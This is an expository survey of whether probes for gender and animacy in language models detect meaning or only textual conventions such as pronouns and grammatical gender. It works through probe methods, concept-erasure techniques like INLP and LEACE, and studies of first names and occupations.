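# Do probes for gender and animacy in language models detect meaning or only conventions of text?

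## Gender, animacy and what a probe measures

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text, usually one word at a time, from a very large collection of documents. It represents text as long lists of numbers, and since about 2015 researchers have trained small classifiers, called probes, on those numbers to find out what information they contain. Among the properties researchers have looked for are gender and animacy, which is roughly whether something is alive and can feel. Probes for both often score well, but the scores are hard to interpret because ordinary text refers to a woman as "she" and a stone as "it". A probe that detected only which pronouns go with a word would do about as well on most words as one that detected something about what the word means.

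### Activations, probes and directions

A language model first cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a list of numbers for each one. In a transformer, the dominant design for language models, each list then passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention module adds information from other positions in the text, and then a small network works on each position separately and adds its result (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). A token's list at a given layer is its activation there. After the last layer, the model turns the list into a probability for every possible next token.

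An activation therefore belongs to a particular occurrence of a word. In "his sister is a nurse", attention can carry information about the sister into the activation of "nurse" by the model's middle layers.

To build a probe, a researcher collects words with known labels, say "female" and "male", records the model's activation for each, trains a classifier on some of them and tests it on the rest. The model itself does not change. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, calls the basic idea simple, and in its commonest form it is. A linear probe computes

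score = w · h + b

where h is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length and b is a constant. A positive score means "female", a negative one "male". The weights w also pick out a line through the space of possible activations, and w · h gives each word's place along that line. This is what researchers mean by a direction. A gender direction orders words from male to female, an animacy direction from inanimate to animate. (There are ways to get one without training a classifier, for instance from the differences between pairs such as "he" and "she".) It is an assumption that a model keeps a property along a single straight line at all. Barez and colleagues treat it as a useful approximation, with known counterexamples.

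High accuracy on held-out words shows that a simple formula can recover the property from the activations. But Barez and colleagues note that the probe may depend on something merely correlated with the property, that the model's later layers may never use the information, and that a complicated enough probe can find patterns in noise. The control task is a standard safeguard against the last problem. The researcher gives the same words random labels and subtracts the probe's accuracy on those from its accuracy on the real ones. This doesn't help with gender, because random labels break the link with pronouns as thoroughly as the link with meaning, so a probe that detected only pronouns would still pass.

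A probe for gender can use pronouns even when the model stores the meaning plainly. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that this kind of mixing can happen under conditions fairly favourable to the probe. In their example, an activation has just two numbers, one for a person's gender and one for their profession. The gender number alone sorts every example correctly. But standard training favours the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two groups, and if profession also separates the few examples nearest the boundary, tilting the boundary towards profession widens the gap. The probe then uses both numbers, and its accuracy doesn't reveal this because it is no higher than with gender alone.

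### Kinds of gender

"Gender" covers several things that a probe can fail to distinguish. Grammatical gender is a noun's agreement class, which determines the form of its articles and adjectives. Spanish "mesa" (table) is feminine, so it takes "la", although tables have no sex. Semantic gender is the gender specified by a word's meaning, as with "sister", or by what a text says about a person. Stereotypical gender is one that people or texts associate with a word whose meaning leaves gender open, such as "nurse".

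In English, a pronoun mostly follows the person's gender, so a speaker who knows that a certain nurse is a man says "he", whatever the stereotype. In German, it can follow either the person's gender or the noun's grammatical gender. Pronouns are awkward evidence because they indicate what the speaker takes the referent to be, but they are also words that tend to appear shortly after certain other words.

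In the most common words, grammatical gender, meaning, word ending and pronoun all agree. Spanish "hermana" (sister) is grammatically feminine, refers to a female, ends in the "-a" of most feminine nouns, and takes the pronoun "ella" (she). Training a probe on "hermana" and "hermano" (brother) therefore gives it no information about which of these properties to use.

### Animacy and how languages mark it

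*The Cross-linguistic Role of Animacy in Grammar Structures* (Gregorio, Gay and colleagues, 2025) defines animacy as the degree to which people perceive a noun's referent as alive and sentient. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) adds the capacity for intentional action. Linguists usually treat animacy as a scale, with humans above animals and animals above objects. Longer versions put the speaker and the hearer at the top. According to *Effects of Animacy in Grammar and Cognition* (Vihman and Nelson, 2019), most if not all languages have grammatical structures that interact with such a scale, and a split into animate and inanimate is too coarse to describe them.

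Some languages encode the animacy ranking in their pronouns. *The interpretation and grammatical representation of animacy* (Toosarvandani 2023) describes the Zapotec of Santiago Laxopa, in the Mexican state of Oaxaca, which has four third-person pronouns: "le'" for elder humans, "leba'" for other humans, "leb" for animals and "lenh" for inanimate things. Nouns and adjectives don't mark these categories, so speakers must choose a pronoun by what it refers to. The ranking also limits where pronouns can appear. In closely related varieties, a short object pronoun can attach to the verb in "she kicked it", where "it" is an animal. But in "it bit her" the object outranks the subject, so speakers must use the free-standing form.

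Other languages express animacy elsewhere in the grammar. Gregorio and colleagues mention Russian, where animate and inanimate direct objects take different forms; Georgian, where verbs agree in number with animate subjects but stay singular with inanimate ones; and Navajo, which orders the participants in a clause by animacy. English has no such rule and shows animacy only indirectly, through the choice between "who" and "which" or "she" and "it", and through verbs like "hope" that take a living subject.

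Gregorio and colleagues asked whether the strict animacy rules of some languages appear as tendencies in others. They took sentences in which annotators had marked the sense of each noun (a "bat" that flies, a "bat" for hitting balls), sorted the senses into three animacy classes and trained two multilingual models to assign the classes. On a scale where 100 is perfect, the better model scored above 97 in ten of twelve languages, but 91.9 in Chinese and 77.9 in Korean. They then labelled nouns in grammatically annotated text from 11 languages, none of which has a strict animacy rule for the constructions they studied. More animate nouns were more often plural, came earlier in the clause, and more often named the one who acts or headed a relative clause. The familiar link between animacy and being the subject was much less reliable, because subjects that do not act on anything were considerably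 less animate.

A probe for animacy could use these tendencies as cues, beating chance in any of the 11 languages by detecting word order and who does what to whom, even if the activations held no information about life or sentience. The labels are also less reliable than the high scores suggest. When native speakers checked the classifier on 102 sentences per language, its accuracy on nouns for humans ranged from 79% to 100%, but its accuracy on non-human living things fell as low as 38%, in Dutch. Gregorio and colleagues point to borderline cases such as plants and microorganisms, which people also struggle to classify. A noun's animacy can also change from text to text, as when a story gives a rock feelings, so an individual thing may differ in animacy from its kind.

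### Where meaning and wording disagree

Separating meaning from wording requires words for which the two imply different labels. In the table, a "meaning probe" is an imaginary probe that responds only to what the referent is like, and a "convention probe" responds only to the articles and pronouns that accompany the word.

| Conflict case | Meaning probe would predict | Convention probe would predict |
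|---|---|---|
| German "das Mädchen" (the girl), a neuter noun | female | neuter, along with "das Auto" (the car) |
| Spanish "la persona" (the person), a feminine noun, used of a man | male; without context, neither gender | feminine, along with "la mesa" |
| An English ship that the writer refers to as "she" | inanimate, no gender | female, and probably animate |
| A male pet dog, "it" in one text and "he" in another | animate and male both times | inanimate after "it", animate and male after "he" |

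The German word "Mädchen" (girl) looks like the clearest case. The ending "-chen" makes any noun neuter, so the word's gender has nothing to do with girls. Even here, the article and the pronoun can differ in gender, since the article is always "das" but a later pronoun may be "es" (it) or "sie" (she). A probe whose only labels are male and female also cannot label a word neuter, so a score near the middle could mean either that the word is neuter or that the probe has no gender information to use.

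The pet is the least clear of the four cases. *When Language Models Fall in Love* (2023) points out, following older linguistic work, that animacy in language depends partly on the speaker's closeness to the thing, so a speaker may treat their own dog as more animate than an unfamiliar one. If so, calling the dog "he" instead of "it" conveys something about how the owner regards it, and a probe whose output changes with the pronoun may still be detecting meaning. Something similar holds when a sailor calls a ship "she".

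### What learning from text leaves open

One argument seems to settle the question without any testing. On this view, a text-only model learns only from the statistics of text, with no exposure to actual girls or dogs, so its gender direction must be a text statistic too.

Knowing that the direction was "learned from text statistics" tells us where it came from but little about what it now responds to. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, makes this distinction when discussing the well-known claim by Bender and colleagues that language models stitch together sequences of words they have seen. The claim is trivially correct as a description of the task, but it needs evidence if it is about the method the model uses to do the task. Yetman's main example is Othello-GPT, a model that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. After being retrained with a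 quarter of the possible games missing, it was tested on games from the full range and made legal moves 99.98% of the time, which a table of memorised sequences could not do.

But generalising is not enough to establish meaning. In another of Yetman's examples, a translation program sorts English words by the letter pairs they contain. Given the new word "kitty", it finds that the word shares most of its pairs with "kitten" and returns the French "chaton". The translation is correct, but the program used only spelling. Yetman still counts the program's groupings as representations, though of letter pairs, and takes no position on whether language models represent features of text or of the world.

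We therefore need to find out which cases a direction generalises over. If "mesa", "persona" and "hermana" all land at one end, the direction follows agreement. If "hermana", "Mädchen" and "queen" land there and "mesa" does not, it follows something much closer to being female. The model would have learned either direction from text. Studies of the training text can narrow the options. In *Beyond Binary Animacy*, Li (2025) found that training data alone could not fully explain how sensitive models were to animacy in a type of English relative clause. But a corpus analysis can exclude only the patterns it counts, and text has many others.

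### Three tests

The most direct test uses words whose grammatical gender conflicts with the gender of the person they refer to. "Mädchen" (German for "girl") is grammatically neuter, so if it scores as female, the probe's direction is not following the article. The direction could still reflect other conventions of text, since German texts about girls also often mention mothers, dresses and first names. Conflict words are also few and unusual, so a surprising score on one of them may be noise. A failure is easier to interpret. If "persona", which is grammatically feminine, scores as female in sentence after sentence about men, the direction at least partly tracks grammatical agreement.

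Transfer means fitting the probe on one set of cases and applying it unchanged to another, such as new words, a second language or pictures. Success shows that the probe has not just memorised a list, but what else it shows depends on what the two sets have in common. New English nouns for women also occur with "she", so a probe that detects only that pattern could transfer to them. Spanish and French often give equivalent nouns the same gender ("persona" and "personne" are both feminine), so a direction that encodes only grammatical gender could transfer between them. Pictures are a harder test because they contain no articles, but the models that process them have typically learned from captions. When transfer fails, the model may still represent the property, because the probe may have relied on some peculiarity of its training words.

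Neither of those tests touches the question of whether the model does anything with the direction. For that a researcher has to intervene, by changing the activation and watching the output. The activation can lose its component along the direction,

h′ = h − (w · h / ‖w‖²) w

or receive an extra push along it, or take over the matching component from a different sentence. If the odds of "she" against "he" then change as predicted, the direction has some causal influence on the model's choice of pronoun. If they stay put, the result is less informative than it looks, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere as well.

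An intervention based on a probe has the same faults as the probe. In the two-number example from Kumar and colleagues, removing the tilted "gender" direction also damages the profession number. A model that classified professions without using gender would get worse at it after the removal, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that it had relied on gender. Gender interventions have a further limit because most experiments measure the effect on pronouns. A direction that represented only "the next pronoun is *she*" would pass that test.

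### When an activation represents a property

This leaves open what it would take for an activation to represent gender. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria from the philosophy of cognitive science as building blocks for a theory of representation. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information to do its task, and it must be possible, at least in principle, for an activation to misrepresent the property.

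An ordinary probe shows that a model carries information about a property by predicting that property on new inputs. This alone doesn't show that the model represents the property. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) gives the example of tree rings, which carry information about a tree's age, though nobody would say that the tree represents how old it is.

Showing use requires an intervention that makes the property less certain, leaves other properties roughly unchanged, and worsens the output in the expected way. Harding illustrates the importance of the last condition with a model that continues "the man with the children" and gives "is" 99% and "are" 1%. If the activation represents whether the subject is singular, blurring that should move the two verbs towards 50% each. A shift to 99% "was" and 1% "were" would also worsen the output, but it would be evidence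 of something else. Similarly, blurring gender in a sentence about a queen should make "he" and "she" about equally likely without making the sentence incoherent.

For the third criterion, the researcher corrects the activation and checks whether the model's output improves. In one of Harding's toy examples, a model is given a sentence in which a doctor told a patient "she was unwell". The model interprets "she" as the patient, but when the pronoun is "he", it picks the doctor, so it may represent the doctor as male. If it does, and the rest of the text shows that the doctor is a woman, setting the doctor's activation to female should correct the answer.

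Conflict cases are informative because whether an activation is a mistake depends on what the direction represents. Suppose the activation for the feminine noun "persona", used of a man, sits at the feminine end of a direction. That is wrong if the direction represents the gender of people, but correct if it represents agreement class. If correcting the activation improved the model's answers about the man without changing the articles it uses, that would favour the first reading.

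Yetman accepts something close to Harding's first two criteria but drops the third, because accuracy and success do not always go together. A map of Toronto with only the highways right still serves a driver who stays on the highways. Yetman also objects that Harding ties representation to a single task, when a representation of a feature should help explain behaviour wherever that feature matters. This second objection seems a good one for gender, and it suggests a remedy for the pronoun problem. After changing the direction, researchers could ask the model whether the person could be somebody's grandmother and check whether that answer changes too.

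Harding sets aside the dispute over whether a text model's states can refer to things in the world, because even if they can, it remains open which features they represent. Harding also allows that if two properties occur together in the training data and no intervention can change one without the other, there may be no fact about which of them the activations represent. This could be true of a gender direction, and then the question of whether it represents meaning or convention would have no answer, even if the probe were very accurate.

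## English word pairs: how a gender direction is computed and what else it picks up

The best-known gender direction comes from ten pairs of English words, and in all ten the meaning and the usual pronoun agree. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, built it from word embeddings made by the program word2vec. Each embedding is a list of 300 numbers that word2vec gave a word according to the words that surround it in Google News articles. Unlike an activation, a word's embedding stays the same wherever the word occurs.

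Bolukbasi and colleagues took ten word pairs, including "she" and "he", "daughter" and "son", and "Mary" and "John", and subtracted one embedding from the other in each pair. They found a single direction that captured most of the differences. The differences were not parallel, partly because some words have a second use, such as "man" as an exclamation.

They also asked crowdworkers for words that are gendered by definition, such as "waitress", and words that carry a gender stereotype, such as "sewing". Labelling a word female if it was closer to "she" than to "he" gave the expected answer for 92% of the definitional words and 89% of the stereotyped ones. With "Mary" and "John", the figures were 75% and 87%. So a pair of words that differ in meaning sorts stereotyped words almost as accurately as definitional ones, and a pair of first names sorts stereotyped words more accurately than definitional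 ones.

"Male" lies on the female side of the direction, though not as far along as "female". Bolukbasi and colleagues speculated that phrases like "male nurse" might be the reason. If they are right, the words that appear near "male" have affected its position more than its meaning has. But counts of neighbouring words don't explain the direction either. "Male nurse" is several times more common in text than "female nurse", because writers tend to leave out what readers expect, yet "nurse" still comes out female, so the direction must reflect more than which words appear side by side.

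### Three ways to compute a direction

The simplest method is to average the activations of the female words, average those of the male words, and subtract:

w = mean(female) − mean(male)

Bolukbasi and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the line along which a set of points varies most. If dᵢ is the difference between the two words of pair i, the direction is the vector u of length 1 that maximises

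Σ (u · dᵢ)²

Because of the square, this formula gives the same result regardless of which word in a pair is the female one. It finds the line along which paired words differ most, whatever the reason.

The third method is to train a linear classifier and keep its weights. With yᵢ = 1 for female words and −1 for male ones, logistic regression, a standard choice, finds the w and b that minimise

Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w · hᵢ + b)))

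This heavily penalises words on the wrong side of the boundary and barely penalises words far into the correct side, so the words near the boundary have the most influence on w.

### An example with two numbers

Suppose that an activation consists of two numbers. One is for meaning, with 1 for female and −1 for male, and the other is for the pronoun cue, with 1 for "she" and −1 for "he". Every woman in the training words is at (1, 1) and every man at (−1, −1). The difference of means is then (2, 2), every pair differs by (2, 2), and the widest gap between the groups also lies along that line. All three methods return the direction (1, 1), which weights meaning and pronoun equally. (Only the line matters here, not the length.)

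We can now add two kinds of conflict case in the same numbers as the ordinary words. A woman disguised as a man, whom the narrator calls "he", is at (1, −1) with the label "female". A man disguised as a woman is at (−1, 1) with the label "male". The female average moves to (1, 0) and the male average to (−1, 0), so the difference of means points along (1, 0), the direction of meaning alone.

| Word | Activation | Score on (1, 1) | Score on (1, 0) |
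|---|---|---|---|
| A woman, with "she" | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| A woman, with no pronoun | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| A ship, with "she" | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| A disguised woman, with "he" | (1, −1) | 0 | 1 |

The original direction gives the same score to the ship and the woman without a pronoun. Testing on ordinary women and men would not reveal this, because both directions classify all of them correctly.

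The methods differ in how many conflict cases they need. If one word in ten is a conflict case, the difference of means gives (1, 0.8), and the ship still scores 0.8 against the woman's 1. A classifier that maximizes the gap between the two classes moves to (1, 0) after a single conflict word, since its boundary depends only on the nearest examples. In principal component analysis, conflict cases can have no effect. If the researcher pairs each disguised woman with a disguised man, the difference is (2, −2), and the top component stays at exactly (1, 1) until such pairs are the majority. Pairing the disguised woman with an ordinary man works better, because both go with "he" and differ only in meaning.

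Real activations have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and none of them is labelled "meaning". But the ten pairs of Bolukbasi and colleagues are all of the (1, 1) and (−1, −1) type, so they give no reason to prefer one direction over the other. In Spanish or French, such pairs would also differ in grammatical gender.

### Why a classifier uses a feature it does not need

Kumar and colleagues prove that a probe may mix in a feature it does not need, but their proof assumes four conditions. First, the activation must split cleanly into features of the concept and other features. Second, the concept's features alone must classify every training example correctly. Third, the other features must also give the right label for the examples nearest the boundary of an ideal probe, which uses only the concept's features. Fourth, training must favour the widest gap between the two classes, as logistic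 regression does on such data if it runs long enough.

When the probe tilts slightly towards the other features, the nearest examples move away from the boundary. Some examples further off may move closer, but they are far enough away that the smallest distance still grows. In the two-number example, the nearest words are 1 from the boundary when the probe is (1, 0) and about 1.41 when it is (1, 1).

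A conflict case therefore helps only if it is hard to classify. The disguised woman at (1, −1) breaks the third condition because she is one of the examples nearest the boundary and her pronoun matches the wrong label. If her meaning number were 5 instead of 1, she would be too far from the boundary to affect the classifier, and its direction would return to (1, 1). Adding a few easily classified conflict cases to the training set therefore does not guarantee a probe that detects only meaning.

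Kumar and colleagues suggest measuring the problem directly on the minority of examples in which the usual correlation fails:

spuriousness = |1 − A / A*|

Here A is the probe's accuracy on that minority, and A* is the accuracy on the same minority of a second probe, which cannot have learned the correlation because the correlated label never varied in its training data. For gender, this would mean training the second probe on women and men who all take the same pronoun, which again requires conflict cases.

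### What random labels can rule out

Control tasks, the comparison with random labels, instead measure how much a probe memorises. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced them in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes on ELMo, a language model from before the spread of transformers, to label words as nouns, verbs and so on. For the control, each distinct word got a random label that it kept in every sentence. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a difference, or selectivity, of 26 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Because it learned the random labels nearly as well as the real ones, its high accuracy on the real task was weak evidence about what ELMo encodes.

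Barez and colleagues take high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property. For gender this test is too lenient, because a probe that detects only pronouns also passes. The control is also uninformative if the test consists entirely of words the probe has not seen in training. A probe can learn a random label only for a word it has seen, so control accuracy is then 50% by construction, and subtracting it lowers every score by the same amount.

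*Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises a further objection. Its prompt-based probe reached 74.5% accuracy on random labels, which would make it unselective, but other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper's explanation is that accuracy on random labels depends on the activations as well as the probe. Activations contain the word's identity, which determines its random label.

More recent work has designed controls to test for a specific alternative explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes activations from the step-by-step reasoning of two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to predict which activations will produce the right answer when copied into another run. Activations from early steps succeed more often than those from late steps, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The researchers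 therefore trained control probes with the real labels shuffled among activations at the same position. All 50 main probes beat their controls.

The equivalent for gender would be to shuffle the labels "female" and "male" among words that go with the same pronoun. This is a much better control than random labels, but it doesn't work in ordinary English, because if every word that goes with "she" is female, shuffling leaves the labels unchanged.

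Another baseline is a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. In *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025) probed BERT, RoBERTa and similar models for the gender of the people in 396,347 short biographies, and compared each model with a random copy. They measured how compactly a probe could encode the labels as it saw more examples, rather than its accuracy, because this rewards information that is easy to extract. Gender was easiest to extract at the final layer, but at some point before it, usually in the late layers, the random copy did better than the trained model. Even a random network passes on traces of the words in its input, and biographies normally refer to their subjects by pronoun, so much of what a probe finds in biographies may be available without any learned meaning.

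### What remains after the direction is gone

If a single direction held all of a model's information about gender, removing that direction should remove all of the information. Bolukbasi and colleagues removed the gender direction they had computed from all words that are not gendered by definition, so that "nurse" was equally close to "she" and "he". Gonen and Goldberg (2019) then examined the edited embeddings in *Lipstick on a Pig*.

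Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 most male and 500 most female words by the original direction, leaving out words like "mother" and "king", and used a standard algorithm to sort the edited embeddings into two clusters without labels. The clusters matched the original genders for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before the edit. A classifier with curved boundaries, trained on 1,000 edited words, identified the former gender of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy. For a second method, which aimed during training to confine gender to one of the embedding's numbers, such a classifier reached 96.5%. Gender could still be recovered because words kept their neighbours; "nurse" was no longer nearer to "she", but it was still near "receptionist" and "caregiver". Gonen and Goldberg concluded that the direction measures a word's gender association but "does not determine it".

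The result is strong evidence that a single direction does not contain all the gender associations. It is weaker evidence about meaning, because none of the words tested has a gender in its definition. The remaining associations could reflect topics, such as care work and sport, that correlate with gender.

The same ambiguity affects a later test on BERT. In *Is Probing All You Need?*, Levy, Goldman and Tsarfaty (2023) applied an eraser called RLACE, which searches for the edit that does the most damage to the best possible linear classifier. They then compared a probe with "indicator tasks", which use the distances between activations and involve no training. One indicator tests whether words are closer to career terms or family terms. The other tests whether a word with a strong gender association has neighbours with the same association.

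| Measure | Before erasure | After erasure |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, accuracy | 99.95% | 48.7% |
| Career and family association, effect size | 1.17 | 1.13 |
| Word's gender score against its neighbours', correlation | 0.638 | 0.601 |

The probe could no longer detect gender, but the indicators had barely changed. Levy and colleagues consider the indicators more faithful, and they are right that a failed linear probe does not show that the information is absent. But career and family terms differ in subject as well as in gender association, so an eraser that removed only gender ought to leave some of that difference. The indicators also depend on the gender direction, because Levy and colleagues used the original direction to decide which words counted as male or female.

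### Erasing a concept

*Null It Out* (2020) later introduced a more thorough eraser, iterative nullspace projection (INLP). It trains a linear classifier, removes the classifier's direction from every activation, and repeats this on what is left until no linear classifier does better than guessing the more common label. But each round also removes any other information along that direction. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that removing the difference of means once blocks linear classifiers of gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP. The later rounds had much the same effect as removing random directions.

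In *LEACE* (2023), researchers from EleutherAI and three other institutions explained why one step can be enough. They proved that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess exactly when the average activation is the same for every class. One half of the proof is short. For the usual loss functions, a linear classifier's average loss is at least what it would be if each example sat at the average of its class. If those averages coincide, the examples are indistinguishable and the classifier might as well guess. The LEACE method makes the averages equal with the smallest possible change:

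r(h) = h − W⁺PW(h − μ)

Here μ is the overall average activation. W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, P picks out the direction that correlates with the label, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. With two classes, the method removes only one direction.

Applying LEACE to BERT's activations for biographies reduced the accuracy of gender prediction to chance, while accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The gap between women and men in how often the classifier recognised their profession shrank from 0.198 to 0.084, but rose back to 0.158 after the researchers retrained the profession classifier on the edited activations.

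The guarantee covers only linear classifiers. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reports that after LEACE, gender could still be predicted with 96.3% accuracy from one set of word embeddings and 98.6% from biographies. Stronger erasers reduced the first figure to around 53%, but they also reduced the embeddings' agreement with human judgements of word similarity from 0.70 to between 0.56 and 0.58, compared with 0.69 after LEACE.

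Results on newer models also depend on the eraser. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) compares erasers on Llama, Qwen2 and Mistral models of 3 to 7 billion parameters, but the property erased is whether an answer is correct, not gender. RLACE reduced detection to chance (about 0.50, where 1 is perfect), but after 32 rounds of INLP detection was still between 0.72 and 0.75.

It is unclear what successfully erasing gender would produce. *LIBERTy* (2026) leaves LEACE out of its tests on gender because gender in its data switches between two values and has no "absent" state, whereas a symptom can be absent from a medical record. LEACE does not mathematically require an absent state, since it only makes the average activations for the two genders equal. But the model may not treat an activation halfway between "queen" and "king" as a monarch of unknown gender.

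The more serious obstacle is correlation. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, proved a result that applies directly to meaning and pronouns. Suppose a researcher wants to erase the pronoun cue and keep the person's gender. Ideally the erased activations would have the same average for "she" and "he", both overall and among women and men taken separately. Let m₁ be the average erased activation for women and m₀ the one for men, and let a and b be the share of women among people called "she" and "he". The overall averages for the two pronouns are then

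a·m₁ + (1 − a)·m₀ and b·m₁ + (1 − b)·m₀

They are equal only if (a − b)(m₁ − m₀) = 0. In ordinary text a is close to 1 and b is close to 0, so m₁ must equal m₀, and a linear probe can no longer tell women from men. The researcher therefore can't remove all the information about the pronoun without also losing the meaning.

He and colleagues tested this on four image models with 85 pairs of facial attributes. In every model, the attribute that LEACE was supposed to erase was still detectable within groups. They propose equalising the averages within each group instead of overall, which requires examples of all four combinations, including women called "he" and men called "she".

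Nonlinear erasers have the same problem. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) prove that their eraser can remove gender and keep everything else if gender is statistically independent of everything else. They acknowledge that otherwise perfect removal and perfect preservation may be incompatible. In real data, gender can be strongly correlated with other attributes. In the face data used to test *MANCE* (2026), another recent eraser, the labels for "male" and "wearing lipstick" have a correlation of about 0.80 in absolute value.

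### Amnesic probing

Erasure can also test whether a model uses what a probe finds. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP to remove grammatical properties from BERT's last layer, then measured how well the model still predicted words. Removing part-of-speech information cut its accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, while removing the same number of random directions cut it only to 89.7%. Removing information about where phrases begin made no difference, even though a probe had detected it with 85% accuracy. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy was almost unrelated to how much removing the property affected word prediction.

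To check whether INLP had also removed correlated properties, they gave the correct labels back to the model as extra numbers and retrained its output layer. This restored the accuracy for most properties but not for the grammatical relations between words, so in that case INLP had removed something else as well. When the LEACE researchers repeated the part-of-speech experiment across BERT's layers, their method removed 17 dimensions while INLP removed 360, and the largest effect was at the eleventh layer instead of the sixth.

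Kumar and colleagues tested amnesic probing's assumption that a classifier relies on a concept if removing the concept lowers its accuracy. They trained classifiers on data in which an unwanted concept never varied, so the classifiers could not have learned to use it, and then removed that concept with INLP. One classifier detected whether a tweet mentioned another user, and the concept was the author's gender. Removing it should have had no effect, but accuracy eventually fell below 60%, close to guessing, wherever the concept and the task were correlated in the data given to INLP. Amnesic probing would have led to the false conclusion that the classifier relied on gender.

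In the two-number example, removing the direction (1, 1) moves an ordinary woman from (1, 1) to (0, 0). A model would then fail to choose the right pronoun whether it had relied on meaning or only repeated the earlier pronoun. A woman without a pronoun moves from (1, 0) to (0.5, −0.5), keeping half of her meaning number.

### Choosing a direction by its effect

Instead of fitting a direction to labels and testing its effect afterwards, one can search for the direction with the right effect from the start. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Fabien, a researcher at the organisation SaferAI, did this with GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. (Distributed Alignment Search is a related method.)

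The experiment uses pairs of sentences such as "but her favorite color is" and "but his favorite color is". For a direction d of length 1, the researcher takes the activation of the second sentence and replaces its component along d with the one from the first:

h′ = h_his − (d · h_his) d + (d · h_her) d

If d carries all the gender information, the model should now continue as though it had read "her". The success score is the fraction of the difference in probability that the swap reproduces for a word like "pink", where 1 is the full difference and 0 is no effect. The method, which Fabien named Causal Direction Extraction, adjusts d step by step to bring all of the model's next-word probabilities as close as possible to those for the "her" sentence.

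Fabien trained the direction on simple sentences in which "She took" leads to "her". It carried over to the colour sentences, to sentences like "Arden loves to dance, but", where the model has to predict "she" or "he", and to French. RLACE did nearly as well. The direction of an ordinary probe failed, doing almost as badly as the difference between the output weights for "she" and "he". This failure is striking because such probes are usually very accurate, and it fits Kumar and colleagues' account of probes mixing in other features.

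The colour sentences rule out a direction that represents only "the next pronoun is *she*", since the answer there is not a pronoun, but they leave open a direction for everything that goes with "she" in text, such as "pink" and dancing. None of the post's examples includes a person whose gender conflicts with the pronoun or the stereotype. Fabien also pointed out that the success score does not penalise a direction for carrying more than gender, and tried to compensate by checking the direction's effect on sentences about politics and simple facts.

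Fabien later added a note to the post expressing less enthusiasm for the method. On ordinary web text with the names and pronouns swapped, the method worked much less well than on the handwritten sentences, while removing the plain difference of means still worked reasonably well. Removing the gender direction also did not consistently reduce the model's bias on standard tests.

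## First names and artificial French: does the direction follow frequencies in the training text?

"Mother" and "she" are at one extreme of gender, so they reveal little about how a gender direction orders the cases in between. First names cover the whole range, from Margarete, who is nearly always a woman, through Jody, who could be either, to Luis, who is nearly always a man. If a name's score on the direction rises with the share of women among people with that name, the model may have learned who usually has the name, or only how often "she" appears near it in the training text.

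### First names in four open models

In *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, An, Baumler and colleagues (2025) started from the ten word pairs of Bolukbasi and colleagues but dropped "Mary" and "John" so that no first name helped define the direction. They averaged each remaining word's activation over 6,000 Wikipedia sentences. Half already contained the word, and in the other half they substituted it for its counterpart. Both words of a pair therefore appeared in the same sentences, so differences between contexts cancelled out. The direction is the first principal component of the paired words. It accounted for 32% to 42% of the variation among them, depending on the model, compared with 18% for random word pairs in Llama.

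They then put each of 470 American first names into the same 240 sentences and averaged again. To validate the direction, they trained one classifier to predict a name's usual gender from the whole activation and another to predict it from the score on the direction alone. They also asked each model directly whether a person with the name was male or female, and compared the scores and the answers with the share of women among people with that name in US records.

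| Model | Accuracy, whole activation | Accuracy, direction only | Correlation of score with share of women | Correlation of answer with share of women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.5% | 75.2% | 0.65 | 0.87 |
| Mistral-7B | 74.0% | 67.8% | 0.40 | 0.91 |
| OLMo-7B | 76.6% | 80.6% | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 65.7% | 70.6% | 0.44 | 0.85 |

A random direction scored between 47% and 56%, so the direction does carry information about names, even though no names were used to find it. In two models, the single number scored higher than the whole activation. This can happen because a classifier with thousands of numbers per name and only about 330 names to learn from will fit a lot of noise.

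The last two columns are harder to reconcile with the idea that the direction is the model's representation of gender. Mistral's answers match the population better than any other model's, but its direction matches worst. Much of the information Mistral uses to answer the question must be elsewhere in its activations or appear only after the question is asked.

### Occupations in the sentence and in biographies

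An and colleagues next gave the models prompts like "Jody is a nurse. Is Jody male or female?" These models read from left to right, so only the second "Jody" can carry information about nursing. Occupations held mostly by women moved the second occurrence of the name towards the female end, and those held mostly by men moved it towards the male end. The probability of the answer "female" shifted the same way. In every model except OLMo, the answers changed little for strongly male or female names and most for ambiguous ones.

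A sensible guess about a person's gender should behave this way, and so should a prediction of the next pronoun. Being a nurse is good evidence about the gender of someone named Jody but adds little for someone named Margarete, and the same evidence makes "she" the more likely next pronoun.

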